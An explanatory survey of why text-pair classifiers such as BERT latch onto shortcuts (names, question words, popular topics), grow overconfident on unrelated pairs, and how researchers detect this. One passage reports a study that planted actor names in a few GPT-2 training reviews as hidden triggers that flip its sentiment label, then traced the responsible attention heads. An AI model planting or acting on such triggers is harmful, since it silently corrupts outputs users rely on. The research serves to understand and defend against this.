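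Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the models rely too heavily on names without understanding how names affect meaning. The second test supports this most directly because it keeps the names and changes most of the other words. For example, the models had to distinguish "Will it be difficult to get a US Visa if Donald Trump gets elected?" from "Will the US accept Donald Trump?" However, the test also keeps the first word, so question form could contribute to these errors. RoBERTa also filled in the new words, and some of its rewrites may have kept the original meaning.

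In the first test, a model that relied mainly on names should reject the pair when one name is changed. A model that still accepts the pair is giving the name too little weight and the other shared words too much. These errors and the ones with "before" and "after" are more like those on PAWS.

The third test suggests that the choice of name also matters. Replacing Hillary Clinton with Nicole Perez in both questions shouldn't affect whether they are duplicates, but swaps like this changed about one decision in ten. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a decision as changed only if the probability also moved by more than 0.1. One possible reason is that questions about certain public figures are unusually likely to be duplicates in QQP.

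### Retrievers that prefer the name to the answer

A search system can make the opposite mistake to type matching, by returning a text that names the right subject but contains nothing of the right type. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested for this with questions such as who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. They gave eight retrievers, most of them bi-encoders, a choice between two documents:

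- The wrong document repeats the game's name twice, then says that the game received mixed reviews.
- The right document says that Ubisoft published the game, but the same four unrelated sentences come before and after this statement.

None of the eight retrievers preferred the right document on more than 8% of the 250 questions, and six preferred it on less than 3%. The wrong document in the example doesn't mention a company, so a system that checked only for the right answer type would have rejected it.

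Names only partly explain these results. The wrong document is also much shorter and puts the relevant subject at the start, and Fayyaz and colleagues found in separate tests that retrievers favor both features. The right document's vector also has to represent its unrelated sentences, which dilutes the relevant content.

In a more even comparison, the two documents differed only in their first sentence. Both sentences named the subject, but only one gave the answer. Both versions of the retriever Dragon clearly scored the document with the answer higher, but a version of Contriever trained without labeled queries did not. The better retrievers therefore respond to the answer, but the other features can easily outweigh it.

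Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the name. It compared two documents that both contained the answer, followed by two more sentences, which mentioned the subject again in only one of the documents. Retrievers scored that document higher, but this preference was weaker than those for short documents, early answers and exact matches between names.

### Question form and popular topics

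In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) searched QQP for cues automatically, whereas researchers usually think of a cue first and then design a test for it. Without using the labels, they trained a grammar that generates both questions of a pair as a single tree. Each leaf holds either two aligned words, such as "how" and "how", or a word with no counterpart in the other question.

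They then looked for parts of the trees that occur more often with one label than the other, using mutual information:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) · log [ p(z, y) / (p(z) · p(y)) ]

Z is 1 if a pair's tree contains the part and 0 if it doesn't, Y is the label, and the sum covers all four combinations of Z and Y. The result is zero if the part's presence is independent of the label.

Finally, they grouped similar parts into cues and tested BERT and RoBERTa on pairs where each cue pointed to the right label and on pairs where it pointed to the wrong one. The training set had about 65,000 pairs, half of them paraphrases.

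| Cue | Training pairs with the cue | Most common label | BERT: cue right / cue wrong | RoBERTa: cue right / cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question word | 17,264 | Paraphrase, 60.3% | 90.3% / 75.0% | 91.1% / 76.9% |
| Different question word | 3,348 | Non-paraphrase, 70.8% | 87.4% / 81.2% | 89.6% / 78.8% |
| Both ask how to do something | 9,684 | Paraphrase, 66.2% | 90.3% / 71.2% | 92.3% / 73.0% |
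| Same popular topic | 2,179 | Paraphrase, 82.9% | 98.4% / 56.9% | 96.2% / 66.7% |

The popular topics include New Year's resolutions, a third world war, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. A shared famous name is therefore a good predictor of duplicates in QQP, which could explain some of the errors that CheckList found.

Sharing a question word is a much weaker cue than sharing a topic, since half of all the pairs are paraphrases anyway, but it is eight times as common. If we treat each group as a single cue, the mutual information with the label is about 0.011 bits for a shared question word and 0.012 bits for a shared topic, while knowing the label with certainty would give 1 bit. Over the whole dataset, the two cues are about equally informative, and neither is very informative alone.

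The cues only partly explain the gaps between the two accuracy figures. A shared question word is a correct cue only on paraphrases and a wrong one only on non-paraphrases, so a model that accepted pairs too readily would show a gap even if it ignored the cue. Comparing pairs with the same label avoids this problem. BERT wrongly accepted 25.0% of non-paraphrases with the same question word and 12.6% of those with different ones. It accepted 90.3% of true paraphrases with the same question word and 81.2% of those with different ones. Both differences are in the direction one would expect if BERT used the cue.

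These results don't prove that the cue caused the errors. Questions that start the same way probably share other words too, and Friedman and colleagues say only that their cues are at least correlated with what the models use. The topic result also comes from a small sample. If the 16,000 validation pairs resemble the training pairs, only about 90 of them share a popular topic without being paraphrases.

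### Why question form is a poor measure of answer type

These results are only weak evidence that BERT matches answer types in QQP, because the first word of a question is a rough guide to what it asks for. "How many people live in Kenya?" and "How do I learn Swahili?" both begin with "how", though one asks for a number and the other for a method. "What" is even less informative, because it can introduce a question about almost anything.

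Questions with different first words can also ask for the same kind of thing. "How can I lose weight?" and "What is the best way to lose weight?" both ask for a method. In Friedman and colleagues' grammar, the "same question word" group also includes some pairs that match "how" with "what". Including these pairs makes the group a slightly better measure of answer type, but a worse measure of identical wording.

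A more direct test would be to label each question with its answer type, then compare non-duplicate pairs in which both questions begin with the same word. If BERT classified these pairs as duplicates more often when their answer types matched, question form alone could not explain the difference.

### Two answers of the same kind

Some of the clearest cases of classifiers confusing things of the same type come from programs that grade answers. Given a question, these programs decide whether a candidate answer is equivalent to a reference answer. *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) tested BEM, a BERT model trained for this task on answers to SQuAD questions. BEM graded 1,688 answers that a language model gave to questions from ROPES, a dataset about cause and effect.

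BEM disagreed with human graders on 702 of the answers, or 42%. It accepted "Thursday" for "Wednesday", "less" for "more", and "planet B" for "planet A". The F1 score for word overlap worked better. It disagreed with the graders on 51 answers with a threshold of 0.5, and on 303 even with a poorly chosen threshold of 0.3.

A second BERT model that Li and colleagues trained on the same SQuAD-based data treated "apple" as equivalent to "pear" and "king" as equivalent to "queen". After they added training examples written to clearer grading rules, the model rejected these pairs. But its agreement with expert judges on 371 disputed answers from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* rose only from 27.5% to 34.2%.

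In each of these errors, the two answers are of the same type and also close in meaning. Li and colleagues attribute BEM's errors to the closeness in meaning. Apples and pears are both fruit, but they also appear in similar sentences, so BERT's vectors for them are likely to be similar. Testing the model on answers that share a type but little else, such as a medieval king and a modern footballer for a "who" question, could separate the two explanations.

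ROPES may also exaggerate the pattern. Many of its questions offer two options, such as more or less of something. A wrong answer to such a question is nearly always the other option, so most of BEM's false matches would have the right answer type whatever caused them.

### Cue words that don't carry over

If a model relies on cues specific to its training data, it should do worse on text from elsewhere. Shen and Lam (2021), in *Towards Domain-Generalizable Paraphrase Identification by Avoiding the Shortcut Learning*, observed that the accuracy of paraphrase models falls dramatically in a new domain. They conjecture that the models rely on cue words found only in one dataset. QQP's popular topics would be an example, because a shared mention of New Year's resolutions is little evidence that two sentences from a technical manual match.

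Shen and Lam also designed a training method that makes the network learn features for every word in the input, and it improved results in new domains. The improvement fits their explanation, but making a model use more of each text could help even if cue words weren't the problem.

The PAWS experiments measure how well training in one domain carries over to another. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller network, DIIN, on QQP with and without PAWS pairs from two sources. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve.

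| Training data | Test on Quora PAWS pairs | Test on Wikipedia PAWS pairs |
|---|---|---|
| QQP only | 32.4% | 46.0% |
| QQP and Quora PAWS pairs | 77.8% | 70.5% |
| QQP and Wikipedia PAWS pairs | 58.5% | 92.9% |

Training on word-swapped pairs from either Wikipedia or Quora helped on the other, but much less than training on pairs from the same source. The Wikipedia set helped less on Quora questions than the Quora set did, even though it was about four times as large. So part of what the network learned about word order was specific to the kind of text it was trained on.

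But datasets can share the same cues, so a low score in a new domain isn't a reliable sign of shortcuts. In question answering, Mikula and colleagues found that training methods designed to reduce a model's reliance on a cue often lowered its scores on other datasets. Models that relied more on a cue sometimes did much better on those datasets.

### Which cues can affect unrelated pairs?

A cue can cause many errors in an all-pairs test only if many non-matching pairs share it. Suppose one question in five starts with "How" and one in 1,000 mentions Donald Trump. About one pair in 25 then has "How" in both questions, but only one in a million has the name in both. Among the 8.5 billion pairs in the QQP test, that is about 340 million with "How" and 8,500 with the name.

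If BERT wrongly accepted 30% of the pairs that share the name, as in the CheckList tests, it would make about 2,550 errors. It would make the same number on the "How" pairs by accepting only one in 133,000. There are many other names, but most are rarer than this one. A weak cue can therefore cause as many errors as a strong one if it appears in far more unrelated pairs.

Shared names and heavy word overlap should matter most among the nearby pairs, which made up only about a third of BERT's false matches on QQP. In the five false matches that Mussmann and colleagues printed, the paired questions have no names in common and lack the kind of word overlap found in PAWS or HANS. For example, the questions about seasonal affective disorder and puberty share little more than "How do I".

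Many Wikipedia sentences mention a person, a place or a date, so an unrelated sentence can often contain the right type of answer. The second text in WikiQA is a statement, so similar question forms can't explain the errors there. Answer type and shared verbs are likelier causes.

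## Why is the classifier confident when it is wrong?

A pair classifier combines the evidence in two texts into one score, which it converts to a probability. A sentence that contains the right answer type and shares a verb with the question can score high even if it is about a different topic, because training never taught the classifier to lower the score when topics differ. The classifier also has no output to indicate that a pair is unlike those it was trained on.

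In one of the WikiQA errors that Mussmann and colleagues printed, the question is "what is gravy made of?" and the sentence says that Amaretto is made from apricot pits or almonds.

### How a question word can pick out an entity

BERT gives each word piece in the two texts a vector and updates it in every layer. Part of the update comes from attention heads, 12 per layer in the smaller BERT. Each head computes three new vectors for every word piece, called its query, key and value. To update one word, the head compares that word's query q with the key k of every word in both texts, then takes a weighted average of the values v:

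a_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d)

output = Σ_i a_i · v_i

Here d is the length of the vectors, and the weights a_i add up to 1.

Suppose training has produced an attention head in which the query for "what", in a question about what something is made of, matches the keys of ingredients. In an invented example, q · k / √d is 4 for "almonds" and 0 for 20 other word pieces. The weight on "almonds" is then e⁴ / (e⁴ + 20), or 0.73. In a sentence without an ingredient, all 21 weights would be 0.05, and the head would return the average of the value vectors. The vector for "what" therefore changes when the sentence names an ingredient, whether or not it also mentions gravy.

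This change still has to reach the token at the front of the input, because the output layer uses only that token's vector. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, traced how information reaches that token in three search models: MiniLM (33 million parameters) and two sizes of MonoBERT, a version of BERT trained for search. In the early and middle layers, the words of the query and the document exchange information. The results then collect in the vectors for the query's words, and the front token takes in most of them only in the last few layers.

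### Heads that match words

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, worked out what many of MiniLM's attention heads do. They used path patching, which compares two nearly identical inputs. In one example, a document says that Quebec is a small city in Canada, and a second version adds another "Quebec" at the end. They ran the model on both, then repeated the first run with one head's output copied from the second. If the score rises, that head carries information about the extra word.

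Lu and colleagues found 13 "matching heads" that connect each word in the query with identical or similar words in the document. Four heads in the second-to-last layer then pass the results to the first token, and most of them favour the query's rarer words. When Lu and colleagues replaced the matching heads' outputs with averages, the mean logit for documents with an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4, which correspond to probabilities of 0.994 and 0.012.

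Lu and colleagues also tried adding a similar word instead of the same one, such as "Toronto" after the sentence about Quebec, and the same four heads carried the signal. This is close to type matching, since Toronto and Quebec are both cities, but the query already names a city. For a "where" question, a head would have to connect the word "where" with the name of a place, which they didn't test. The matching heads may not be suited to this, because their attention tends to follow similarity of meaning, and "where" isn't close in meaning to "Quebec".

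Lu and colleagues tested a simple formula built from the matching heads and the rarity of the query's words. Across 12 datasets, its scores had a typical correlation of 0.84 with MiniLM's, which accounts for about 71% of the variation in MiniLM's scores. Type matching could contribute to the rest. They tested the formula only on the ten documents that BM25 ranked highest for each query, so it might work less well for documents unrelated to the query.

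### A model that may accept by default

Vast and colleagues found signs that MiniLM relies more on evidence of irrelevance than on evidence of relevance. Some of its attention heads are more active between the query and the document when the document is irrelevant.

Vast and colleagues also tested a query and an unrelated document to which all three models gave a probability of relevance near zero. They blocked all attention except the front token's attention to itself, then raised that attention from 0 to 1. MiniLM's probability of relevance rose as well, with a correlation of 0.92. In normal use, a front token that attends mostly to itself takes in little from either text. They suggest that MiniLM's score rises when the model detects no signs of irrelevance.

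In the same experiment, a MiniLM trained on harder non-matching documents, selected by another search model, predicted "relevant" at every level of attention. A model that defaults to "relevant" would accept an unrelated document that lacked the signs of irrelevance the model had learned. Most of QQP's non-duplicates are also hard because the two questions tend to be on similar topics, so a QQP classifier could have learned a similar default.

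The evidence for such a default is weak, and Vast and colleagues describe that evidence as early. The experiment used a single pair, and blocking nearly all attention puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. MonoBERT also behaved differently from MiniLM. As attention increased, the smaller version's probability went both up and down, and the larger version's was almost uncorrelated with attention. Mussmann and colleagues' classifier started from the same pretrained BERT as the smaller MonoBERT, so it may not work like MiniLM.

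### Names that decide the label

A few heads can be enough to carry a cue to the output. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, showed this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They planted one actor's name only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. Just 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, but the names had a large effect on accuracy:

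| Test reviews | Original name | "Positive" actor | "Negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to trace the effect to a short route through the network. An early layer adds information to the name's vector, and a few attention heads in the last two layers use that information to shift the output towards a label. The most important of these heads attends more to the planted name than to a random one.

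To check this, they ran the model on reviews with a random name, but replaced the activity along this route with the activity from a run with the "negative" actor's name. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones, so the rest must travel by other routes.

Matching by answer type would need a more complicated mechanism than the one in the film reviews, where a name always shifts the prediction towards the same label. A date should raise the score for a "when" question but not for a "who" question, so the model would have to combine information from both texts.

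### Has anyone found answer type inside a model?

Nobody appears to have located a computation that matches answer types in a pair classifier, but there is some evidence that BERT has the information needed for one. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) trained small classifiers, called probes, on BERT's vectors to see what information each layer contained. One probe sorted names into 18 categories, such as person and place. It worked about as well on the original BERT as on versions fine-tuned to answer questions, so BERT seems to learn these categories in pretraining. But a probe can't show whether the model uses the information for its answers.

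The closest evidence comes from *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (Ramnath, Nema and colleagues, 2020), which fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD and estimated how much each word in the passage contributed to the answer at each layer. For "how many" and "how much" questions, the share of the passage's numbers that were among a layer's five most important words rose from 5.6% in the first layer to 17.7% in the second-to-last.

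One question asks how many times the Broncos have played in the Super Bowl. BERT's later layers gave high importance to the answer, "eight", but also to "four" and "second", which are unrelated to the question. We would expect this if BERT first collected candidates of the right type and then chose among them. However, the answers to these questions are numbers, and answers in general became more important in later layers, so the correct number could account for part of the increase.

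BERT gave exactly the right number for 87% of these questions. When the passage contained more than one number, its average confidence was 86.5%, compared with 80.4% for other kinds of questions. Having several candidates of the right type therefore doesn't necessarily make a model unsure. But this model never had to reject a passage as unrelated.

### From cues to a large logit

Even without knowing which heads are involved, we can see why a combination of ordinary cues would produce a high score. If the cues are independent of each other within matching pairs and within non-matching pairs, the logit that gives the correct probability is a sum:

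z = ln[P(match) / P(non-match)] + Σ ln[P(cue | match) / P(cue | non-match)]

Suppose half the training pairs match, so the first term is zero, and 90% of matching sentences contain the right answer type but only 10% of non-matching ones do. This cue adds ln 9, or 2.2, to the logit, which gives a probability of 0.90. If a shared verb is an equally good cue, a sentence with both has a logit of 4.4 and a probability of 0.988.

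If every training pair is on topic, as in the toy model, the data don't determine how much a different topic should subtract from the logit. If the model happens to subtract nothing, the sentence about Amaretto scores 0.988, as high as a real answer with the same two cues. If the training data had included unrelated pairs, and a different topic had been 1,000 times as common among non-matches as among matches, it would have subtracted 6.9 from the logit and the sentence would have scored 0.07.

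BERT is more complex than a sum of cues, and it must have some way of penalising unrelated pairs, because it rejects nearly all of them. But with enough pairs, even a penalty that usually works will leave some confident errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that the logits of unrelated pairs follow a bell curve with a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 3. A typical unrelated pair then has a probability of 0.0003, but about one in 32,000 has a logit above 4, which means a probability above 0.98. Among the 8.5 billion pairs in the QQP test, that would be about 270,000 confident false positives, even though BERT would score most unrelated pairs correctly.

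### No output for an unfamiliar pair

The probabilities of "match" and "non-match" always add up to 1. When the input contains little evidence for "non-match", the model will therefore give "match" a high probability, even if the evidence for "match" is also weak. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12 for "match" and 7 for "non-match" give "match" a probability of 0.993, and so do scores of −20 and −25.

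A model might give a probability of 0.5 to a pair of questions that are duplicates on one reading but not on another, and also to a pair unlike anything in its training data. We therefore can't infer from a probability of 0.5 alone that a pair is unfamiliar to the model.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that some networks become more confident as inputs get further from the training data. Their theorem applies to networks built from linear operations and ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes each class's score with a linear formula within each region.

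Take an input x and multiply it by a larger and larger number α. Eventually αx enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the difference between two classes' scores has the form

difference = α · s + c

where s and c are constants. Unless s is zero, the difference grows without limit, and the probability of one class approaches 1. If s is 0.5 and c is 0, the probability is 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20.

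The theorem holds for almost every direction x, provided that no two classes have the same linear coefficients in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, because a normally trained network is unlikely to violate it. They also point out that dividing the scores by a constant doesn't solve the problem, because dividing by 2, for example, only means that α has to be about twice as large to reach the same confidence. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the inputs that cause the problem get high confidence.

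Some classifiers become less confident on inputs far from their training data. A radial basis function network, for example, scores an input by how close it is to the training examples. When the input is far from all of them, every score approaches zero, so with two classes, each gets a probability of about 0.5.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to BERT. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that this excludes even ordinary images, whose pixel values have a maximum. BERT's input is a sequence of word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, each with a fixed vector, so multiplying a text's vectors by 20 doesn't give the vectors of another text. BERT also isn't piecewise linear, and it rescales its vectors in every layer, which limits their size. Still, the theorem shows that a network can be very confident about inputs unlike any in its training data, and that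 its output alone may not reveal the problem.

To reduce this overconfidence, Hein and colleagues added images of random noise to the training data and trained the network to give every class the same probability on them. This also lowered its confidence on real images from unrelated datasets.

### Calibration on QQP and on Twitter

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it should be right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts the predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

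ECE = Σ_k (n_k / n) · |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

Here n_k is the number of predictions in group k, and n is the total. Suppose a model makes 800 predictions with 95% confidence, of which 92% are right, and 200 with 70% confidence, of which 65% are right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 percentage points.

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on QQP and tested them on QQP and on sentence pairs from Twitter. They also tried two ways to improve calibration. Temperature scaling divides the logit by a constant T, which they chose using separate QQP data. Label smoothing trains the model towards probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. The table shows the calibration errors in percentage points.

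| Method | BERT, QQP | BERT, Twitter | RoBERTa, QQP | RoBERTa, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.71 | 8.51 | 2.33 | 9.55 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.97 | 7.15 | 0.88 | 7.86 |
| With label smoothing | 6.33 | 6.30 | 6.11 | 8.91 |
| With both | 8.16 | 5.78 | 8.69 | 5.31 |

On QQP, the models were well calibrated even without correction. On Twitter, BERT's calibration error was three times as large, although its accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 87.6%. Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the calibration error on QQP but helped much less on Twitter.

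BERT's best temperature was 1.34 for QQP and 2.91 for Twitter. A logit of 5 gives a probability of 0.993 before scaling, 0.977 with the QQP temperature and 0.85 with the Twitter temperature. The right temperature therefore depends on the kind of text, and developers need labelled examples of that kind to find it.

The Twitter results don't measure how well calibrated BERT is on unrelated pairs. The sentences come from a different source, but they aren't paired at random, and BERT still classifies most of the pairs correctly.

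Like accuracy, calibration error is an average over all predictions, so it would reveal little in an all-pairs test. Even if BERT gave a probability of 1 to every false match it accepts at 20% recall, they would add only about 0.003 percentage points to its calibration error on QQP.

### Calibrated shortcuts

A model can also be perfectly calibrated on its benchmark while relying entirely on a shortcut. In the QQP data that Friedman and colleagues examined, 82.9% of pairs that shared a popular topic, such as New Year's resolutions, were paraphrases. A classifier that gave each of these pairs a probability of 0.829 from the topic alone would be calibrated on them. It would also give 0.829 to any two questions about New Year's resolutions in an all-pairs test, where a much smaller share would be duplicates.

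The toy model of topic and answer type has the same property. Its probabilities for on-topic pairs were exactly right, but it still gave an unrelated sentence a score of 0.91. Calibration depends on how often a model is right at each level of confidence, whatever the reasons for its predictions.

In *The Reliability Paradox* (2025), Bihani and Rayz asked whether low calibration error means that a model has learned reliable rules. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and three similar models on eight single-text classification tasks. For each prediction, they found the three words that contributed most to it. They called the prediction shortcut-cued if these words were among the 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset.

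On AG News, a task of sorting news stories by subject, all five models had a calibration error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 92% to 97% of their predictions were shortcut-cued. On a hate speech task, the share was almost the same, at 92% to 95%, but the calibration errors were between 0.36 and 0.48. Models that rely heavily on shortcut words can therefore be very well or very poorly calibrated.

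Bihani and Rayz's results don't consistently support their further conclusion that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts. On TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by the kind of answer they call for, BERT had the largest share of shortcut-cued predictions (97.4%) and the worst calibration error (0.39). BART had a smaller share (91.2%) and a calibration error of 0.02.

Their definition of a shortcut is also broad enough to include words that are good reasons for a label, such as "awesome" in a positive review. The 97% figure for AG News therefore doesn't mean that 97% of the predictions were unreliable. Some shortcuts do mislead the models, though. For example, one model classified the TREC question "What do bats eat?" as asking for a description, when it asks for a thing.

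### Correcting for rare matches

Some of the excess confidence comes from the proportion of matches in the training data. Mussmann and colleagues' QQP training set has 124,625 matching pairs and 132,796 non-matching ones, so the odds of a match are 0.94 to 1, compared with about 1 to 190,000 in the all-pairs test. A model trained at near-even odds will give probabilities that are much too high when matches are this rare, even if it weighs the evidence in each pair correctly.

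If we know both sets of odds, we can correct for the difference:

new odds = p / (1 − p) × (test odds / training odds)

For a score of 0.99, the odds are 99 to 1, so the calculation is

99 × (1/190,000) / 0.94 ≈ 0.00055

The corrected probability for a score of 0.99 is about 0.06%. Suppose 1,000 training pairs have this score, and 10 of them are non-matches. The test has only one match for every 190,000 non-matching pairs. The 10 non-matches are out of 132,796 in the training set, so at the same rate we would expect about 14 of the 190,000 to have this score. The 990 matches are 0.8% of all the matches in the training set, so we would expect 0.008 matches with this score.

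The correction subtracts about 12.1 from every pair's logit, so a pair would need an original score of 0.999994 to have a corrected probability of 0.5.

The correction depends on how common matches are in the training data. In WikiQA's training data, only 1,040 of 20,360 pairs match, so a model trained on it has already learned that matches are fairly rare. In the WikiQA test, one pair in 57,000 matches, and the correction lowers a score of 0.99 to a probability of about 3%.

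Mussmann and colleagues observed this kind of overconfidence. They trained a bi-encoder on the original QQP pairs, then searched all possible pairs of training questions for those with a score closest to 0.5. If the scores had been calibrated for these pairs, about half would have been duplicates, but almost none were. They attribute this to the large share of matches in the original data. Only about one in 300,000 of all possible pairs matches, so correcting for this rate would reduce a score of 0.5 to roughly one in 280,000.

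The formula assumes that only the proportion of matches has changed, but the non-matching pairs in the all-pairs test also differ in kind from those in training. At 20% recall, BERT accepts about one in 300 of the nearby non-matching pairs and one in 100,000 of the others. A matching pair is therefore about 60 times as likely to be accepted as a nearby non-matching pair, but 20,000 times as likely as one of the others. A high score is much stronger evidence against one kind of non-match than against the other, so a single correction can't be right for both.

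The correction also can't improve the ranking, because it lowers every logit by the same amount. For example, logits of 6 for an unrelated pair and 5 for a true duplicate become −6.1 and −7.1, so the unrelated pair still ranks first. Temperature scaling preserves the order too, since it divides every logit by the same positive number. Either method could make BERT's probabilities more realistic, but its average precision on all QQP pairs would still be 2.4%.

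## How can one show that a model uses a cue?

The most direct test is to change the cue in the model's input without changing the correct label, and see whether the prediction changes. An older, simpler test is to hide one of the two texts and check whether a classifier can still predict the label. If it can, the dataset contains a cue, but a model that reads both texts may not be using it.

### Hiding one of the texts

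Natural language inference should be impossible without the premise, because the same hypothesis can follow from one premise and contradict another. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words and two-word phrases in the hypotheses. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) trained a recurrent network on the hypotheses alone. Both models did far better than always guessing the most common label.

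| Dataset | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI | 35% | 53.9% | 55.5% |

The cues come from how crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. They saw a premise and wrote one sentence for each label. For contradictions they often used words like "nobody" and "never", and for neutral sentences they often added a reason or a purpose. Some habits may have come from the instructions. SNLI's example of entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most strongly associated with that label.

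Such cues can also come from sources other than crowdworkers. Poliak and colleagues tested a network on ten datasets without showing it the premise, and on six of them it did better than always guessing the most common label. On one dataset that a program had built from templates, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system scored 80.6% with the premise.

Data written by language models contains similar cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT model trained only on SNLI's hypotheses correctly labeled 72% of SNLI's pairs and 88% of pairs written by GPT-4.

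*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports cues in TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Each question comes with a true and a false answer. A classifier that used only six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and its number of negation words, told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

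Gururangan and colleagues also split the test pairs into easy ones, which their classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is weak evidence for this, because the hard pairs may also be harder to understand, and mislabeled pairs are more likely to be among them.

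### What these tests leave open

A test that finds no cues doesn't show that a dataset is free of them. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) illustrates this with artificial examples and published datasets, according to Schlegel and colleagues.

These tests could easily miss answer type as a cue. Suppose half the questions in a dataset are "who" questions and half are "when" questions. For each kind of question, half the sentences name a person and half give a date, and a pair matches whenever the type fits. A classifier that sees only the question or only the sentence can't do better than 50%, because each kind of question and each kind of sentence matches half the time. But a model that reads both can get every label right by matching types.

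A partial-input classifier can also score about as well as a full model for a reason unrelated to cues. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built the ANLI dataset by asking people to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. RoBERTa trained only on ANLI scored 43.3% on the second round of data with both premise and hypothesis, and 42.6% with only the hypothesis. They conclude that the test was so difficult that the premise hardly helped.

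### Replacing one text

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a model given both texts still follows the cues in one. They chose SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly. They then rewrote the premise so that another label became correct, keeping the hypothesis unchanged.

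In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is in a lush green field, so the correct label is "contradiction". In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the correct label becomes "entailment". A model that used only the hypothesis would still predict "contradiction".

An ordinary RoBERTa, trained on both sentences, got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs right, while the word-counting model got 16%. RoBERTa therefore used the premise in most cases, even though SNLI's hypotheses reveal so much about the label. It did worst when the label changed from neutral to entailment, getting 42% of 50 pairs right. So the second half of the paper's title is too strong for some kinds of pairs.

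*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automates the idea. The method takes a pair that the model classifies as related and replaces one text with a random text from the same dataset. The new pair is almost certainly unrelated, so the model's answer should change. The paper defines the model's attentiveness to the replaced text as the share of answers that change.

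They applied this to ten datasets, including QQP and SQuAD 2.0. One of their QQP examples pairs a question about deleting Snapchat messages with one about the best companies to work for. They read 50 of the new QQP pairs and found that the label should change in every one.

Elazar and colleagues found that how much a model relies on one text depends mainly on the dataset. Models didn't always use the cues in the data. GPT-3 became less attentive when its prompt contained more worked examples, although its accuracy on the test data improved.

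Like the all-pairs test, this test uses unrelated pairs, but it is too small to measure errors as rare as BERT's on QQP. A random replacement also changes the topic, the answer type and the shared words at once, so the test can't show which change caused an error.

### Which correlations are spurious?

Before testing whether a model uses a cue, researchers have to decide which cues would be a problem. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that when a task requires understanding language, no single word should predict the label by itself, because the words around it can change what it implies. On this view, any correlation between one word and the label is spurious. They measure its strength with a z-statistic:

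z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word carried no information. With three equally common labels, p₀ is 1/3.

The same formula works for groups of words. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, looked for cues in MNLI, and their percentages imply that about 298 of 1,500 pairs had a negation word in the hypothesis. About 158 of those, or 53%, were contradictions, so

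z = (0.53 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 298) ≈ 7.2

For a single cue chosen in advance, a z above 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Another pattern combined "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. It occurred in only about six pairs, five of them contradictions. It is a better predictor when it appears, but its z is only 2.6.

The statistic grows with the square root of n, so in a large dataset even a slight correlation will be statistically significant. With a hundred times as much data and the same proportions, the z for negation would be 72.

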